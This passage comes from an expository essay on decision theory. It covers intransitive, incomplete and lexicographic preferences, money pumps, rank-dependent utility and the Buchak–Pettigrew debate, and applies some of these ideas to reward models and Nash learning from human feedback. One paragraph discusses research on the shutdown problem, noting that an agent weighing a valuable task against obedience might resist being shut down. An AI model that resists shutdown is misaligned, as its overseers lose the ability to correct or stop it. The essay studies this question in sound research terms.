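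This is a version of the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) based lotteries on the paradox and found evidence of cycles. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum replied that their data could come from people who have transitive preferences that vary over time and who make errors.

### Regret

Loomes and Sugden's regret theory, published in 1982, gives a psychological reason for comparing outcomes in pairs. What someone feels about a result depends on what they would have got from the option they refused. If they get x and would otherwise have got y, its value to them is

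c(x) + R(c(x) − c(y)),

where c(x) is the value of x without any comparison and R adds joy for a positive difference or subtracts regret for a negative one. To compare the two options, we subtract the value of getting y and missing x:

φ(x, y) = c(x) − c(y) + R(c(x) − c(y)) − R(c(y) − c(x)).

The agent averages φ over the possible states of the world. If the options' outcomes are independent of each other, this average is Fishburn's formula, and regret theory is a special case of SSB utility.

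If both options depend on the same draw, regret can produce cycles among tickets that offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. Suppose someone draws a red, white or blue ball, each with probability 1/3.

| Ticket | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Let φ(x, y) be 1 when x exceeds y by 1 and 4 when x exceeds y by 2, with the sign reversed when y is larger. The 4 reflects the assumption that large regrets are disproportionately painful. Y beats X by 1 on red and on white, but X beats Y by 2 on blue. The average of φ(X, Y) is therefore (−1 − 1 + 4)/3 = 2/3, so the agent prefers X. By the same calculation, it prefers Y to Z and Z to X. Tversky's theorem explains why such examples are easy to find. Regret theory has the form he studied, with the states as dimensions, so with three or more states it is transitive only if φ(x,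 y) is proportional to c(x) − c(y), in which case the agent maximises expected utility.

We can also see why regret theory explains Allais's choices only if each option has its own draw. With prizes in millions of francs, let φ(100, 0) = 1, φ(500, 100) = 0.05 and φ(500, 0) = 1.2. The sure 100 million beats the gamble by 0.01 × 1 − 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. If the other two tickets have separate draws, the 10% ticket beats the 11% ticket by

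0.10 × 0.89 × 1.2 + 0.10 × 0.11 × 0.05 − 0.90 × 0.11 × 1 ≈ 0.008.

These are Allais's choices. If both tickets depend on the same numbered balls, the 10% ticket instead loses by 0.005.

Loomes, Sugden and Chris Starmer reported cycles in experiments around 1990. Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti repeated the experiments in 1993 and explained the choices by transitive preferences with random errors. But Regenwetter and colleagues note that this explanation required some error rates above 25%.

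### A lottery that nothing beats

Emil has no best city, since he prefers another city to each of the three. But consider the lottery L that gives him Amsterdam with probability 1/3, Cardiff with probability 1/2 and Bangkok with probability 1/6:

φ(L, A) = 1/2 × (−1) + 1/6 × 3 = 0

φ(L, C) = 1/3 × 1 + 1/6 × (−2) = 0

φ(L, B) = 1/3 × (−3) + 1/2 × 2 = 0.

No city beats L, and no lottery over the cities does either, because φ between L and a lottery is an average of these three zeros. L gives each city a probability proportional to the strength of Emil's preference between the other two. Cardiff gets the largest probability because his preference for Bangkok over Amsterdam is the strongest.

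Every finite list of options has an unbeaten lottery of this kind. The proof uses a game in which two players choose options x and y respectively, and the second pays the first φ(x, y). John von Neumann proved in his minimax theorem of 1928 that every such game has a value v. The first player has a lottery that wins at least v on average, whatever the second does, and the second has one that holds the first to at most v on average. Since φ is skew-symmetric, the players are in the same position, so v is zero. The first player's lottery L therefore has φ(L, y) ≥ 0 for every option y. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, L gives each move a probability of 1/3.

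L is unbeaten only until Emil learns the result. If he draws Amsterdam, he prefers Bangkok and will want to exchange his ticket. He is still vulnerable to the cyclic money pump unless he commits to accepting the draw.

Emil also has no ranking of the cities, and no single number measures how good Cardiff is for him. His choice can depend on what else is available. If only Amsterdam and Cardiff are on offer, he takes Amsterdam, but adding Bangkok makes Cardiff the most likely result of the unbeaten lottery. It is hard to say which city would be best for him, or whether a friend who exchanged his ticket would be helping him.

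*The transitive core* (Nishimura 2012) shows how to recover part of a ranking from cyclic preferences. Its rule ranks x at least as high as y if two conditions hold for every option z. If the agent finds z at least as good as x, it must also find z at least as good as y. If it finds y at least as good as z, it must also find x at least as good as z. If Emil likes Dublin less than the other three cities, the rule ranks all three above Dublin. It doesn't rank Amsterdam above Cardiff, because he prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam but not to Cardiff. Nishimura intends the rule to be cautious, so it leaves options unranked when the agent's preferences don't determine which is higher.

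### Comparing a language model's answers

Developers of language models face a similar choice between scores and comparisons. They commonly ask people which of two responses they prefer, and train a reward model to give each response a score r that predicts the answers. In the standard Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that someone prefers x to y is

P(x, y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

The log odds are then r(x) − r(y), which sum to zero around any loop, as differences in ordinary utility do.

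Here loops can arise even if every rater has transitive preferences. Suppose raters rank three responses, with a third of the raters using each of the professor's three orders. Each response beats one of the others by two to one and loses to the other by the same margin. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer either response in a pair. In 2025 Kaizhao Liu and colleagues proved that, under a probabilistic model of preferences, such loops become almost certain as the number of possible responses grows. Real raters often agree that a response is bad, so we can't infer from this result how often loops affect the responses a developer cares about.

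A general preference model avoids this problem by looking at both responses and predicting which one people will prefer. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, which Yifan Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, gives each response a list of numbers instead of one score. In the simplest version there are two numbers, u and w, and

φ(x, y) = u(x)w(y) − u(y)w(x).

Nakamura studied the same formula for lotteries. The formula fits Emil's preferences if Amsterdam gets the numbers (1, 0), Cardiff (0, 1) and Bangkok (−2, −3). Longer lists of numbers can represent more complicated patterns. Zhang and colleagues report that their model predicts cyclic preferences on which a Bradley–Terry model does no better than guessing.

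Without a score, training needs a different target. In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to produce responses that raters would prefer at least half the time to those of any competing model. This target is an unbeaten lottery over responses instead of cities, although in practice developers also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. *Jackpot!* (2025), by Roberto-Rafael Maura-Rivero and colleagues, connects Nash learning with maximal lotteries, a voting rule that selects an unbeaten lottery over candidates.

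If one response beats every other by a majority, Nash learning without the penalty selects it. Otherwise the model has to randomise, as Liu and colleagues also show. For the three groups of raters above, it would give each response a third of the time, and there would always be another response that two thirds of the raters preferred to the one it gave.

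## Incomplete and lexicographic preferences: several utility functions at once

Frida prefers Cardiff to both Amsterdam and Bangkok but can't compare Amsterdam with Bangkok, so even a utility function that compares options in pairs can't represent her. We can represent her with several ordinary utility functions at once, if we count her as preferring one city to another only when every function ranks the first higher.

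### Gaps and ties

Someone who is indifferent between two jars that each hold ten dollar bills will prefer one if we add a dollar to it. Frida, by contrast, would prefer her Amsterdam trip with an extra day, but she still can't compare the longer trip with Bangkok. *There are no coherence theorems* calls this a preferential gap. Its example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, where adding a dollar to the egg may not make someone prefer it to the album.

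If Frida were indifferent between the short Amsterdam trip and Bangkok, transitivity would require her to prefer the long Amsterdam trip to Bangkok. She doesn't, so she isn't indifferent in the ordinary, transitive sense. But the person in Koida's example, who is indifferent between a gamble and either of two slightly different sums of money, would respond to the extra day just as Frida does. The test therefore can't distinguish a gap in her preferences from an indifference that isn't transitive.

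### Preferring what every function ranks higher

Suppose Frida cares about art and food, and values the cities as follows.

| City | Art | Food |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 2 | 0 |
| Bangkok | 0 | 2 |
| Cardiff | 3 | 3 |

Cardiff has the largest number in both columns, so she prefers it to the other two. Amsterdam has the larger number for art and Bangkok for food, so she prefers neither to the other. If an extra day in Amsterdam adds 0.5 to both columns, the longer trip has 2.5 for art and 0.5 for food. She prefers it to the shorter trip because both numbers are higher, but she still has no preference between it and Bangkok, which has the larger number for food.

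In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved exactly when preferences between lotteries have this form. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, state the theorem for outcomes that form a compact metric space, which includes any finite list. The preferences are transitive and continuous and satisfy independence if and only if there is a set of continuous utility functions such that

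L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M) for every function in the set.

These are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms without completeness, with two changes. Every lottery must also be at least as good as itself, and continuity now means that if each lottery in one converging sequence is at least as good as the corresponding lottery in another, the first sequence's limit is at least as good as the second's. If completeness also holds, a single utility function is enough.

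The table determines Frida's attitude to every lottery over the three cities. A lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise is worth 2 + p on art and 3p on food. It always beats Bangkok on art, and it matches or beats Bangkok on food if p is at least 2/3. Frida then prefers the lottery to Bangkok, but she can't compare the two when p is lower. A coin toss between Amsterdam and Bangkok is worth 1 on each measure, so she can't compare it with either city. She can't prefer the toss to both cities, as Machina's mother does, because neither function can give it a higher value than both.

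Robert Aumann had studied incomplete preferences in 1962, but he looked for a single function that gives the preferred lottery a higher expected value whenever the agent has a preference. Twice Frida's art number plus her food number works, since it gives Cardiff 9, Amsterdam 4 and Bangkok 2. If she maximises it, she will never choose something when she prefers another available option. But Evren (2012) points out in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that such a function only extends her preferences to a complete ranking. The numbers 4 and 2 don't show that she can't compare Amsterdam and Bangkok.

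The functions in the 2004 theorem have the opposite fault, since each may ignore some of the agent's preferences. A free museum pass in Amsterdam would add to art but not to food, so Frida would want it, but someone who maximised only the food column might not take it. Evren identifies preferences that we can represent with a set of functions none of which has this fault.

We can also read the same table more loosely, and say that Frida finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever *some* function gives the first at least as high an expected value. Her preferences are then complete, because each function ranks any two lotteries. Hara and colleagues show that under this rule strict preference is transitive but indifference need not be. Frida is indifferent between Bangkok and both Amsterdam trips, but prefers the longer Amsterdam trip to the shorter. The same set of utilities therefore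 produces the gap under the stricter reading and Koida's intransitive indifference under the looser one.

### Frida as a committee

John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* treats an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function. Frida would consist of an art lover and a food lover. Under the trading rule Wentworth suggests, as *There are no coherence theorems* describes it, she swaps what she has only for something she prefers, which gives each subagent a veto. The art lover blocks a swap of an Amsterdam ticket for a Bangkok one, and the food lover blocks the reverse. An agent indifferent between the two tickets might also keep whichever it had, but it would trade Bangkok for the longer trip to Amsterdam, which Frida's food lover vetoes.

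The committee literally describes some agents, such as a family or a board of directors that acts only when everyone agrees. It is less clear what the committee describes in a single person, because different committees, even of different sizes, can produce the same preferences. For example, adding a third member who values art and food equally would change nothing, since this member agrees whenever the other two do. We therefore can't tell from Frida's preferences alone whether she contains an art lover.

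Vetoes can also leave an agent with a worse option than she could have had. Suppose Frida has the short trip to Amsterdam and can swap it for Bangkok, and then Bangkok for the long trip to Amsterdam. The art lover blocks the first swap, so Frida keeps the short trip.

### Whether gaps lead to dominated choices

Thornley uses gaps to attack the claim that theorems show that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, because it shows that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that are all above zero. But it assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it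 doesn't apply to Frida.

This leaves money-pump arguments, which depend on assumptions about how an agent trades. In 1997 the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested one against gaps. Frida has a ticket to Amsterdam and can swap it for one to Bangkok. If she does, she can then swap Bangkok for a trip to Amsterdam one day shorter than the original. She has no preference between the options at either step, so she may make both swaps and end up with a worse trip than she started with.

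But Frida doesn't have to make both swaps. *There are no coherence theorems* proposes a rule under which an agent that has turned down an option never later chooses anything it likes less than that option. Frida has given up the original Amsterdam trip, so under this rule she must refuse the shorter one and go to Bangkok.

The rule never requires her to act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own later choices. Suppose she turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z, and she prefers X to Y. The rule excludes Y, which would go against her preferences only if she preferred Y to Z. But then she would prefer X to both, and with foresight she would have taken X.

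The rule can fail if the agent lacks foresight. Frida might turn down X because she expects something better, then find that everything left is worse than X. Thornley blames this on her mistaken beliefs, not her preferences, since an agent with complete preferences could make the same mistake.

A commenter found a flaw in the rule's original wording. Suppose Frida turns down a trip to Amsterdam for a lottery that gives her a 99% chance of going to Cardiff and otherwise leaves her at home. She loses, and someone offers her a shorter trip to Amsterdam. The rule absurdly forbids her to accept because she turned down the longer one. Thornley accepted the point and limited the rule to cases in which the agent has learned nothing new since turning the option down.

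Gustafsson rejects rules of this kind. His money-pump argument for completeness assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available to the agent, so the Amsterdam trip Frida gave up can't count against the shorter one. Thornley replies that the argument about AI needs a different premise, that advanced systems will in fact ignore the options they have turned down. He sees little reason to expect this of a system that would lose by it.

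Yudkowsky objected in the discussion that if an agent has no preference between two goods, he can swap them in whichever direction completes a circle. The rule prevents this. He also asked for a concrete example of an agent that is incoherent but not dominated, since a rock also avoids dominated choices because it has no preferences. Thornley answered that we can represent a rock as indifferent between all options, whereas an agent with a gap prefers A to a worse version of A but has no preference between B and either version of A.

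Other commenters argued that decision theory concerns only outward behaviour, and that an agent that sticks to its past choices will eventually look as if its preferences were complete. One respondent conceded that this would happen after a wide enough variety of choices, but said it might take a very long time.

Gaps also cause problems when the agent doesn't know which offer it will get. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two swaps Frida is offered. If it lands heads, she can give up 1 unit of art for 3 of food. If it lands tails, she can give up 1 unit of food for 3 of art. She has no preference between accepting and refusing either swap, so if she refuses whenever she has a gap, she refuses both. But before the toss, a plan to accept whichever swap she is offered gains her 1 unit of each good on average. Refusing both is therefore a dominated plan, even though each refusal is permissible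 when she makes it.

She can avoid this by choosing a whole plan in advance and keeping to it. For the preferences he studies, Evren shows that when the available options include all mixtures of one another, an option is undominated if and only if it maximises the expected value of one function in the representing set. If Frida plans well, she therefore behaves, within any one problem of this kind, as if she had settled on a single weighting of art and food. The gaps in her preferences would show only if she used different weightings in different problems. So Thornley is right that gaps need not lead to dominated choices, but an agent that avoids them by planning ahead may be hard to tell apart from an expected-utility maximiser.

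### Functions in order of priority

An agent can also use several functions one after another. Suppose a traveller ranks trips by safety and considers comfort only when two trips are equally safe. These preferences are lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary. They are complete and transitive, so a utility function can represent them when the list of options is finite. For example, if safety and comfort are whole numbers from 0 to 9, 10 × safety + comfort ranks the trips correctly.

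In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no real-valued function represents such preferences if both quantities can vary continuously. Suppose a function u did. At each level of safety s, the traveller prefers comfort 1 to comfort 0, so u(s, 0) is less than u(s, 1), and some fraction lies between them. At any higher level t, even the uncomfortable trip is better than the comfortable trip at s, so u(s, 1) is less than u(t, 0). The intervals from u(s, 0) to u(s, 1) for different levels of safety therefore never overlap, and each contains a fraction that no other does. So u can't exist, because there are more levels of safety than fractions. We can list all the fractions in a sequence, but we can't do that with all the real numbers in an interval.

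With lotteries, three outcomes are enough to cause the problem. Let trip A have safety 0 and comfort 0, trip B safety 0 and comfort 1, and trip C safety 1 and comfort 0. A lottery with any chance of C, and A otherwise, has an expected safety above zero, so the traveller prefers it to B. If the chance of C is zero, the traveller prefers B. No probability of C makes the traveller indifferent between the lottery and B, which violates continuity, so the method used to measure Dora's utility for Bangkok does not work here.

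We can represent this traveller by a list, with expected safety first and expected comfort second. Hara and colleagues credit Melvin Hausner and James Wendel with showing in 1952 that expected-utility theory without continuity gives a lexicographic representation of this sort. Shakerinava and colleagues also obtained their ordered list of rewards by dropping continuity.

The list can also be combined into a single utility, safety + ε × comfort, where ε is an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every positive real number. The real numbers are Archimedean, meaning that enough copies of any positive number add up to more than any other number. No finite number of ε's adds up to a thousandth of a unit of safety, so utilities that include ε are non-Archimedean. The traveller still maximises expected utility, but the utilities are no longer real numbers.

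Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that safe AI systems must handle both incomplete and lexicographic preferences. They study a game in which a robot helps a human and has to learn the human's utility function from the human's preferences. They prove that the robot always stays under supervision if the human is rational. If the human is only boundedly rational, the robot must model its own uncertainty about what the human wants.

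Gaps in people's preferences matter because developers who train language models often make people choose between two answers. Someone who can't compare the answers may choose one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this person will look boundedly rational to a robot, and conclude that we have to stop assuming human preferences are complete. But reversals alone don't reveal a gap, because indifferent or careless people also reverse their choices. To find gaps, developers would have to improve one answer slightly and see whether the reversals continue, or let people say they can't compare the two.

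Benavoli and colleagues apply lexicographic preferences to the shutdown problem, the problem of designing a useful agent that shuts down when told to and neither prevents nor causes the instruction. If the agent adds the value of obeying to the value of its task, a valuable enough task outweighs obedience. They instead make the value of shutting down depend on what the human has just said, and give it lexical priority over the task. They claim that this solves the problem.

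A large finite weight on obedience would work as well as an infinite one if the task's value had an upper limit and the robot always knew whether an action would count as obeying. An infinite weight makes a difference when the robot is uncertain, but it may then be too strong. A robot that considers its task only to break ties would give up any amount of useful work to raise the probability of obedience by a billionth.

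### Committees of committees

A committee whose members each have a veto can leave some options unranked against each other, but its preferences never form a cycle. This is because if every member ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, every member also ranks A at least as high as C. Emil prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff, Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, so we need several committees to represent him. He finds one option at least as good as another if at least one committee unanimously ranks it at least as high.

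Three members with transitive preferences are enough to produce Emil's loop by majority vote. From best to worst, the first ranks the cities Amsterdam, Cardiff, Bangkok, the second Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam, and the third Bangkok, Amsterdam, Cardiff. Each pair of members forms a committee. The first and third agree only that Amsterdam is better than Cardiff, the first and second only that Cardiff is better than Bangkok, and the second and third only that Bangkok is better than Amsterdam.

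Nishimura and Ok (2016), in *Utility representation of an incomplete and nontransitive preference relation*, prove that any continuous and reflexive relation on a compact metric space can be represented by a set of sets of utility functions. Reflexive means only that each option is at least as good as itself.

On a finite list we can see why nothing escapes. Whenever the agent finds x at least as good as y, we create a committee of two. The first member puts x at the top, then y, then the other options in any order. The second puts the other options at the top in the reverse order, then x, then y. They agree that x beats y and about nothing else. One such committee for each weak preference reproduces the whole pattern, whatever it is. (If the agent can't compare any two options, a single committee with opposite rankings will do.)

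With three cities, we can count the patterns of preference that each kind of representation allows. For each pair, the agent may prefer either city, be indifferent, or have a gap, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 patterns. A single utility function can represent 13 of them and a single committee 29. Committees of committees can represent all 64, so no pattern of preferences among the cities could show that this description is wrong.

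If the options include lotteries and each member must maximise expected utility, the committee account does rule out some preferences. Hara and colleagues show that such committees can represent all reflexive preferences that satisfy independence, and no others. They still can't represent the cautious traveller, because he violates independence. We could also test this account of Emil against Fishburn's. Emil prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff, so the committee account implies that he also prefers an even chance of Amsterdam or Bangkok to an even chance of Cardiff or Bangkok. Fishburn's formula, with the numbers we gave Emil, implies that he prefers the lottery with Cardiff.

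### Limiting the number of rankings

In a 2002 model by Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler, an agent has several strict rankings of the options, and its choice from each menu must rank highest on that menu in at least one of them. They proved that n − 1 rankings are enough to explain any choices from menus drawn from n options.

The proof takes an option x that the agent doesn't choose from the full menu and, for each other option y, a ranking with y first and x second. If the agent chooses y from some menu, the ranking with y first explains the choice. If the agent chooses x, the menu must lack some option y, so x is the highest-ranked option available in the ranking that starts with y, and that ranking explains the choice.

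Two rankings can explain the choices of Sen's guest, who takes the small slice of cake when offered small and medium, but the medium slice when offered all three. The first choice fits the ranking large, small, medium, and the second fits medium, small, large. But two rankings could also have explained any other choices she might have made. There are 24 ways to choose one slice from each menu of two or three, and a single ranking can explain only 6 of them.

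If the theory allows fewer than n − 1 rankings, it rules out some patterns of choice. Suppose Dublin is added as a fourth city and someone chooses Amsterdam from all four. They choose Bangkok when Dublin is missing, Dublin when Cardiff is missing, and Cardiff when Bangkok is missing. Two rankings can't produce these choices. One ranking must put Amsterdam first to explain the choice from the full menu. The agent doesn't choose Amsterdam from any of the three smaller menus, so the second ranking has to explain all three of those choices. But whichever city it puts first, at least one of those menus includes that city and the agent chose another. Three rankings can produce these choices, as they can any choices among four cities.

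We can also limit how the functions relate to each other. Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, describe an agent by its sure preferences, which are transitive but may have gaps, and by its choices between pairs, which may form cycles. The agent never chooses against a sure preference. If it chooses x over y and surely prefers y to z, it must also be willing to choose x over z. From a larger menu, it first discards every option that is surely worse than another. It then chooses from the smallest group of remaining options whose members all beat everything outside the group. This model allows Emil to choose any of his three cities, but it doesn't fit Sen's guest. She takes the small slice over the medium one, and also over the large one if she never takes the largest, so the model implies that she would take the small slice when offered all three.

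How much the theory rules out in choices between pairs depends on what we know the agent is sure of. If the agent is sure of nothing, any pattern of choices between pairs fits. But if we know that Frida is sure she prefers the longer trip to Amsterdam to the shorter one, her choices would refute the theory if she chose Bangkok over the longer trip and always chose the shorter trip over Bangkok.

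## Attitudes to risk and ambiguity: changing how utilities are combined

The cautious traveller, who values a lottery at half its expected utility plus half the utility of its worst outcome, still has no satisfactory representation. But his formula contains an ordinary utility function, so we can keep his outcomes and utilities and accept that he combines the utilities by some rule other than the probability-weighted average. Economists and philosophers have proposed such rules, some for risk, where the agent knows the probabilities, and others for ambiguity, where it doesn't.

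### Weighting outcomes by rank

An agent that dislikes risk might replace each probability p with a smaller weight, such as p². If it does so for each outcome separately, it can prefer a worse option. It would value a coin toss between utilities of 1 and 1.01 at 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1.01, or about 0.5, so it would prefer a utility of 1 for certain, although the toss can't yield less than 1.

In 1982 the economist John Quiggin avoided this problem by transforming the probability of doing *at least as well as* a given outcome. List the utilities from worst to best as u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, and let Pⱼ be the probability of getting at least uⱼ. Then

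V(L) = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁),

where r is an increasing function with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. The agent is sure of u₁, and each possible improvement counts according to the chance of getting it. If r(p) = p², the coin toss is now worth 1 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 1.0025. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the expected utility.

Economists call this rank-dependent utility. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) points out that Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility has the same form. Quiggin meant to describe how people choose, while Buchak means to say how they may rationally choose. *Buchak on risk and rationality* illustrates her motive with someone who prefers £50 for certain to a coin toss for £100 or nothing. Expected-utility theory can explain this preference only if the second £50 is worth less to them than the first. Buchak thinks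 the preference can be rational even for someone who values every pound equally. With r(p) = p², that person values the toss at only £25.

Buchak requires r to be continuous, which excludes the cautious traveller. The traveller's formula is Buchak's with r(p) = p/2 for every p below 1 and r(1) = 1, so r jumps at 1. Cardiff for certain is worth 1 to him, while a 99.9% chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, is worth less than half as much.

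Her theory does allow Allais's choices. Let r(p) = p², and let the utilities of 0, 100 and 500 million be 0, 1 and 2. An expected-utility maximiser with these utilities would take the riskier option both times. The risk-weighted values are:

- Sure thing: 1
- Gamble: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- 11% ticket: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- 10% ticket: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

So the agent takes the sure thing in the first choice and the 10% ticket in the second. To see why, we can collect the terms of the formula so that each outcome has its own weight, r(Pⱼ) − r(Pⱼ₊₁). In the first choice, the gamble's 1% chance of nothing has a weight of 0.0199, almost twice its probability. In the second, the 10% ticket's chance of nothing is also one percentage point higher than the alternative's, but this raises the weight on nothing by only 0.0021, from 0.9879 to 0.99. Baccelli and Mongin report that Allais gave an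 explanation of this kind, arguing that a 1% chance of nothing has a different effect when it stands alone than when there are other chances of nothing.

The rule still requires preferences to be complete and transitive, so it can't represent Frida or Emil. It also requires stochastic dominance, meaning that if one lottery gives at least as high a chance as another of reaching every level of utility, and a higher chance of reaching some level, the agent must prefer the first. Easwaran shows that the rule still requires stochastic dominance even if r takes infinite values, so that the worst outcome has priority over all the others.

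Independence also holds wherever the ranks stay the same. Suppose that balls 12 to 100 pay 500 million in both of Allais's first two options, instead of 100 million. If we raise this shared prize to 1,000 million, the agent's preference between the options can't change. The shared prize ranks highest in both options before and after the change, so it adds the same amount to the value of each. Allais's change, from 100 million to nothing, moves the shared prize from the middle of the gamble to the bottom.

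### Refusing free information

An agent of this kind may pay not to learn something. Suppose Allais's agent, with r(p) = p² as before, can find out whether the ball is one of the first 11 before choosing between the sure thing and the gamble. If it is, the gamble offers a 10/11 chance of 500 million, which is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, compared with 1 for the sure thing, so the agent will take the gamble. If it isn't, both options pay 100 million. An agent that finds out will therefore end up with the same payments as if it had chosen the gamble at the start. Beforehand, it values those payments at 0.9901, less than the sure thing, so it prefers to choose without finding out.

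The agent would refuse to ask even if offered a bonus that added 0.005 to the utility of every outcome. Yet it could have taken the bonus, asked, and still chosen the sure thing, for a value of 1.005. In a review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, Briggs (2015) counts such dominated sequences of choices among the theory's disadvantages.

In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak replies that it depends on what an agent can choose. If the agent can only decide what to do now, it cannot choose its later action any more than it can choose someone else's, so the better sequence was never available. An agent that can settle on a plan and keep to it will take the bonus and then the sure thing. She argues that the agent makes no irrational choice in either case. Her second answer resembles the rule that saves Frida from the money pump, since both require an agent to let an earlier decision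 govern a later one.

### A different utility function near every lottery

Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, replaced independence with a much weaker assumption, that preferences are smooth. Suppose a function V gives the value of each lottery, and V changes smoothly with the probabilities. When the probabilities change slightly, the change in V is approximately

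U(x₁) × (change in p₁) + … + U(xₙ) × (change in pₙ),

where U(xᵢ) is the rate at which V rises with pᵢ. Expected utility changes in exactly this way when the utilities are U(x₁), …, U(xₙ). So if we consider only small changes to one lottery, the agent behaves like an expected-utility maximiser, and U is its local utility function.

The agent with r(p) = p² provides an example. For lotteries over Allais's three sums,

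V = (p₁₀₀ + p₅₀₀)² + (p₅₀₀)².

The local utility of nothing is 0, that of 100 million is 2(p₁₀₀ + p₅₀₀), and that of 500 million is 2(p₁₀₀ + p₅₀₀) + 2p₅₀₀. These depend on the probabilities because V contains squares. The local utilities would be the same whatever the probabilities only if V were linear in them, as expected utility is.

To make Allais's choices, an agent must value 500 million at less than 1.1 times 100 million in the first choice and at more than 1.1 times in the second. The ratio of the local utilities is 1.05 halfway between the sure thing and the gamble in the first choice, and 1.48 halfway between the two tickets in the second. We therefore can't use the utilities from one choice for the other, which is what Bardsley (1993), in *Local utility functions*, means by saying that a local utility function is not invariant under large changes in risk.

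Many results about expected utility nevertheless carry over. An expected-utility maximiser dislikes every increase in spread that leaves the average payment unchanged if and only if its utility function is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the last. Machina showed that an agent with smooth preferences dislikes such increases if and only if all its local utility functions are concave. *Local Utility and Multivariate Risk Aversion* extends this result to risks involving several quantities.

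Smoothness alone rules out very little, because a smooth function can take any values at finitely many points. Some V will therefore fit any finite list of choices between lotteries, unless the choices form a cycle. To predict anything more, we have to say how the local utilities change, for example that the agent becomes more cautious as its prospects improve.

### Pettigrew and Buchak

Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that expected utility can also accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can, if we redescribe the outcomes. His method, which *Buchak on risk and rationality III* sets out in detail, assigns utilities to pairs such as "500 million, from the gamble". The new utility is the outcome's old utility multiplied by its weight in Buchak's formula and divided by its probability. For Allais's gamble, this gives the following figures.

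| Outcome | Probability | Weight | Weight ÷ probability | Old utility | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 0.0199 | 1.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 million | 0.89 | 0.9701 | 1.09 | 1 | 1.09 |
| 500 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |

The expected value of the new utilities is 0.89 × 1.09 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.9901, which is the gamble's risk-weighted value. The two values are equal for every option, so the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected new utility.

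Buchak had objected to earlier proposals of this sort because, if each outcome belongs to only one option, we can give the outcome-option pairs almost any utilities and the agent almost any probabilities. We can then infer nothing about the agent's other choices from its choice between two options. Pettigrew avoids this by using a single function, r, to relate each new utility to the utility of getting the same outcome for certain. Buchak also objected that such rules can be inconsistent when two outcomes are equally good, because their new utilities depend on which we list first. In one of her examples, an outcome's old utility is multiplied by 1.2 on one ordering and by 1 on the other. Pettigrew merges equally good outcomes before calculating, which makes the multiplier 1.1 for both, and Buchak accepts that this works.

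She also objects that the ranking given by the new utilities depends on the zero point of the old ones, which is arbitrary. In the table, 500 million from the gamble ranks below 100 million from the gamble, which may be tolerable. But if we subtract 2 from all the old utilities, they still represent the same preferences, while the new utilities become −3.98, −1.09 and 0, and 500 million ranks highest. So if there is a fact about which of these pairs the agent prefers, the new utilities can't represent it.

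Pettigrew also wants to keep expected utility because he thinks the value an agent gives an option should be an estimate of the utility it will actually produce. Suppose one bet pays 100 units of utility if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise, another does the same for tails, and declining both is worth 50. An expected-utility maximiser values all three options at 50, while Buchak's agent values each bet at 25. However the coin lands, the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the first agent and 6,250 for the second. Pettigrew proves that for any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility, some set of expected utilities is closer to the actual utilities in every state. Buchak replies that these values are meant to rank options, not forecast utility, and that an agent that cares more about bad outcomes has no reason to treat all errors alike.

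Buchak and Pettigrew both multiply a probability, a factor for risk and a utility. Buchak groups the risk factor with the probability, as a measure of how much an outcome matters to the option, while Pettigrew groups it with the utility, as part of how good the outcome is. Both versions rule out the same choices, because Pettigrew restricts the new utilities with Buchak's risk function r.

I think Buchak has the stronger argument. Nobody can offer the agent "500 million, from the gamble" for certain, so its choices can't show how it ranks that pair against others, and the arbitrary ranking confirms that its other preferences don't show this either. But Pettigrew could reasonably answer that people sometimes care how an outcome came about. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which someone would rather a firing squad killed a prisoner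 than do it themselves. We have independent evidence for that preference, whereas the new utilities for Allais's gamble come only from the formula.

### Bets on an unknown urn

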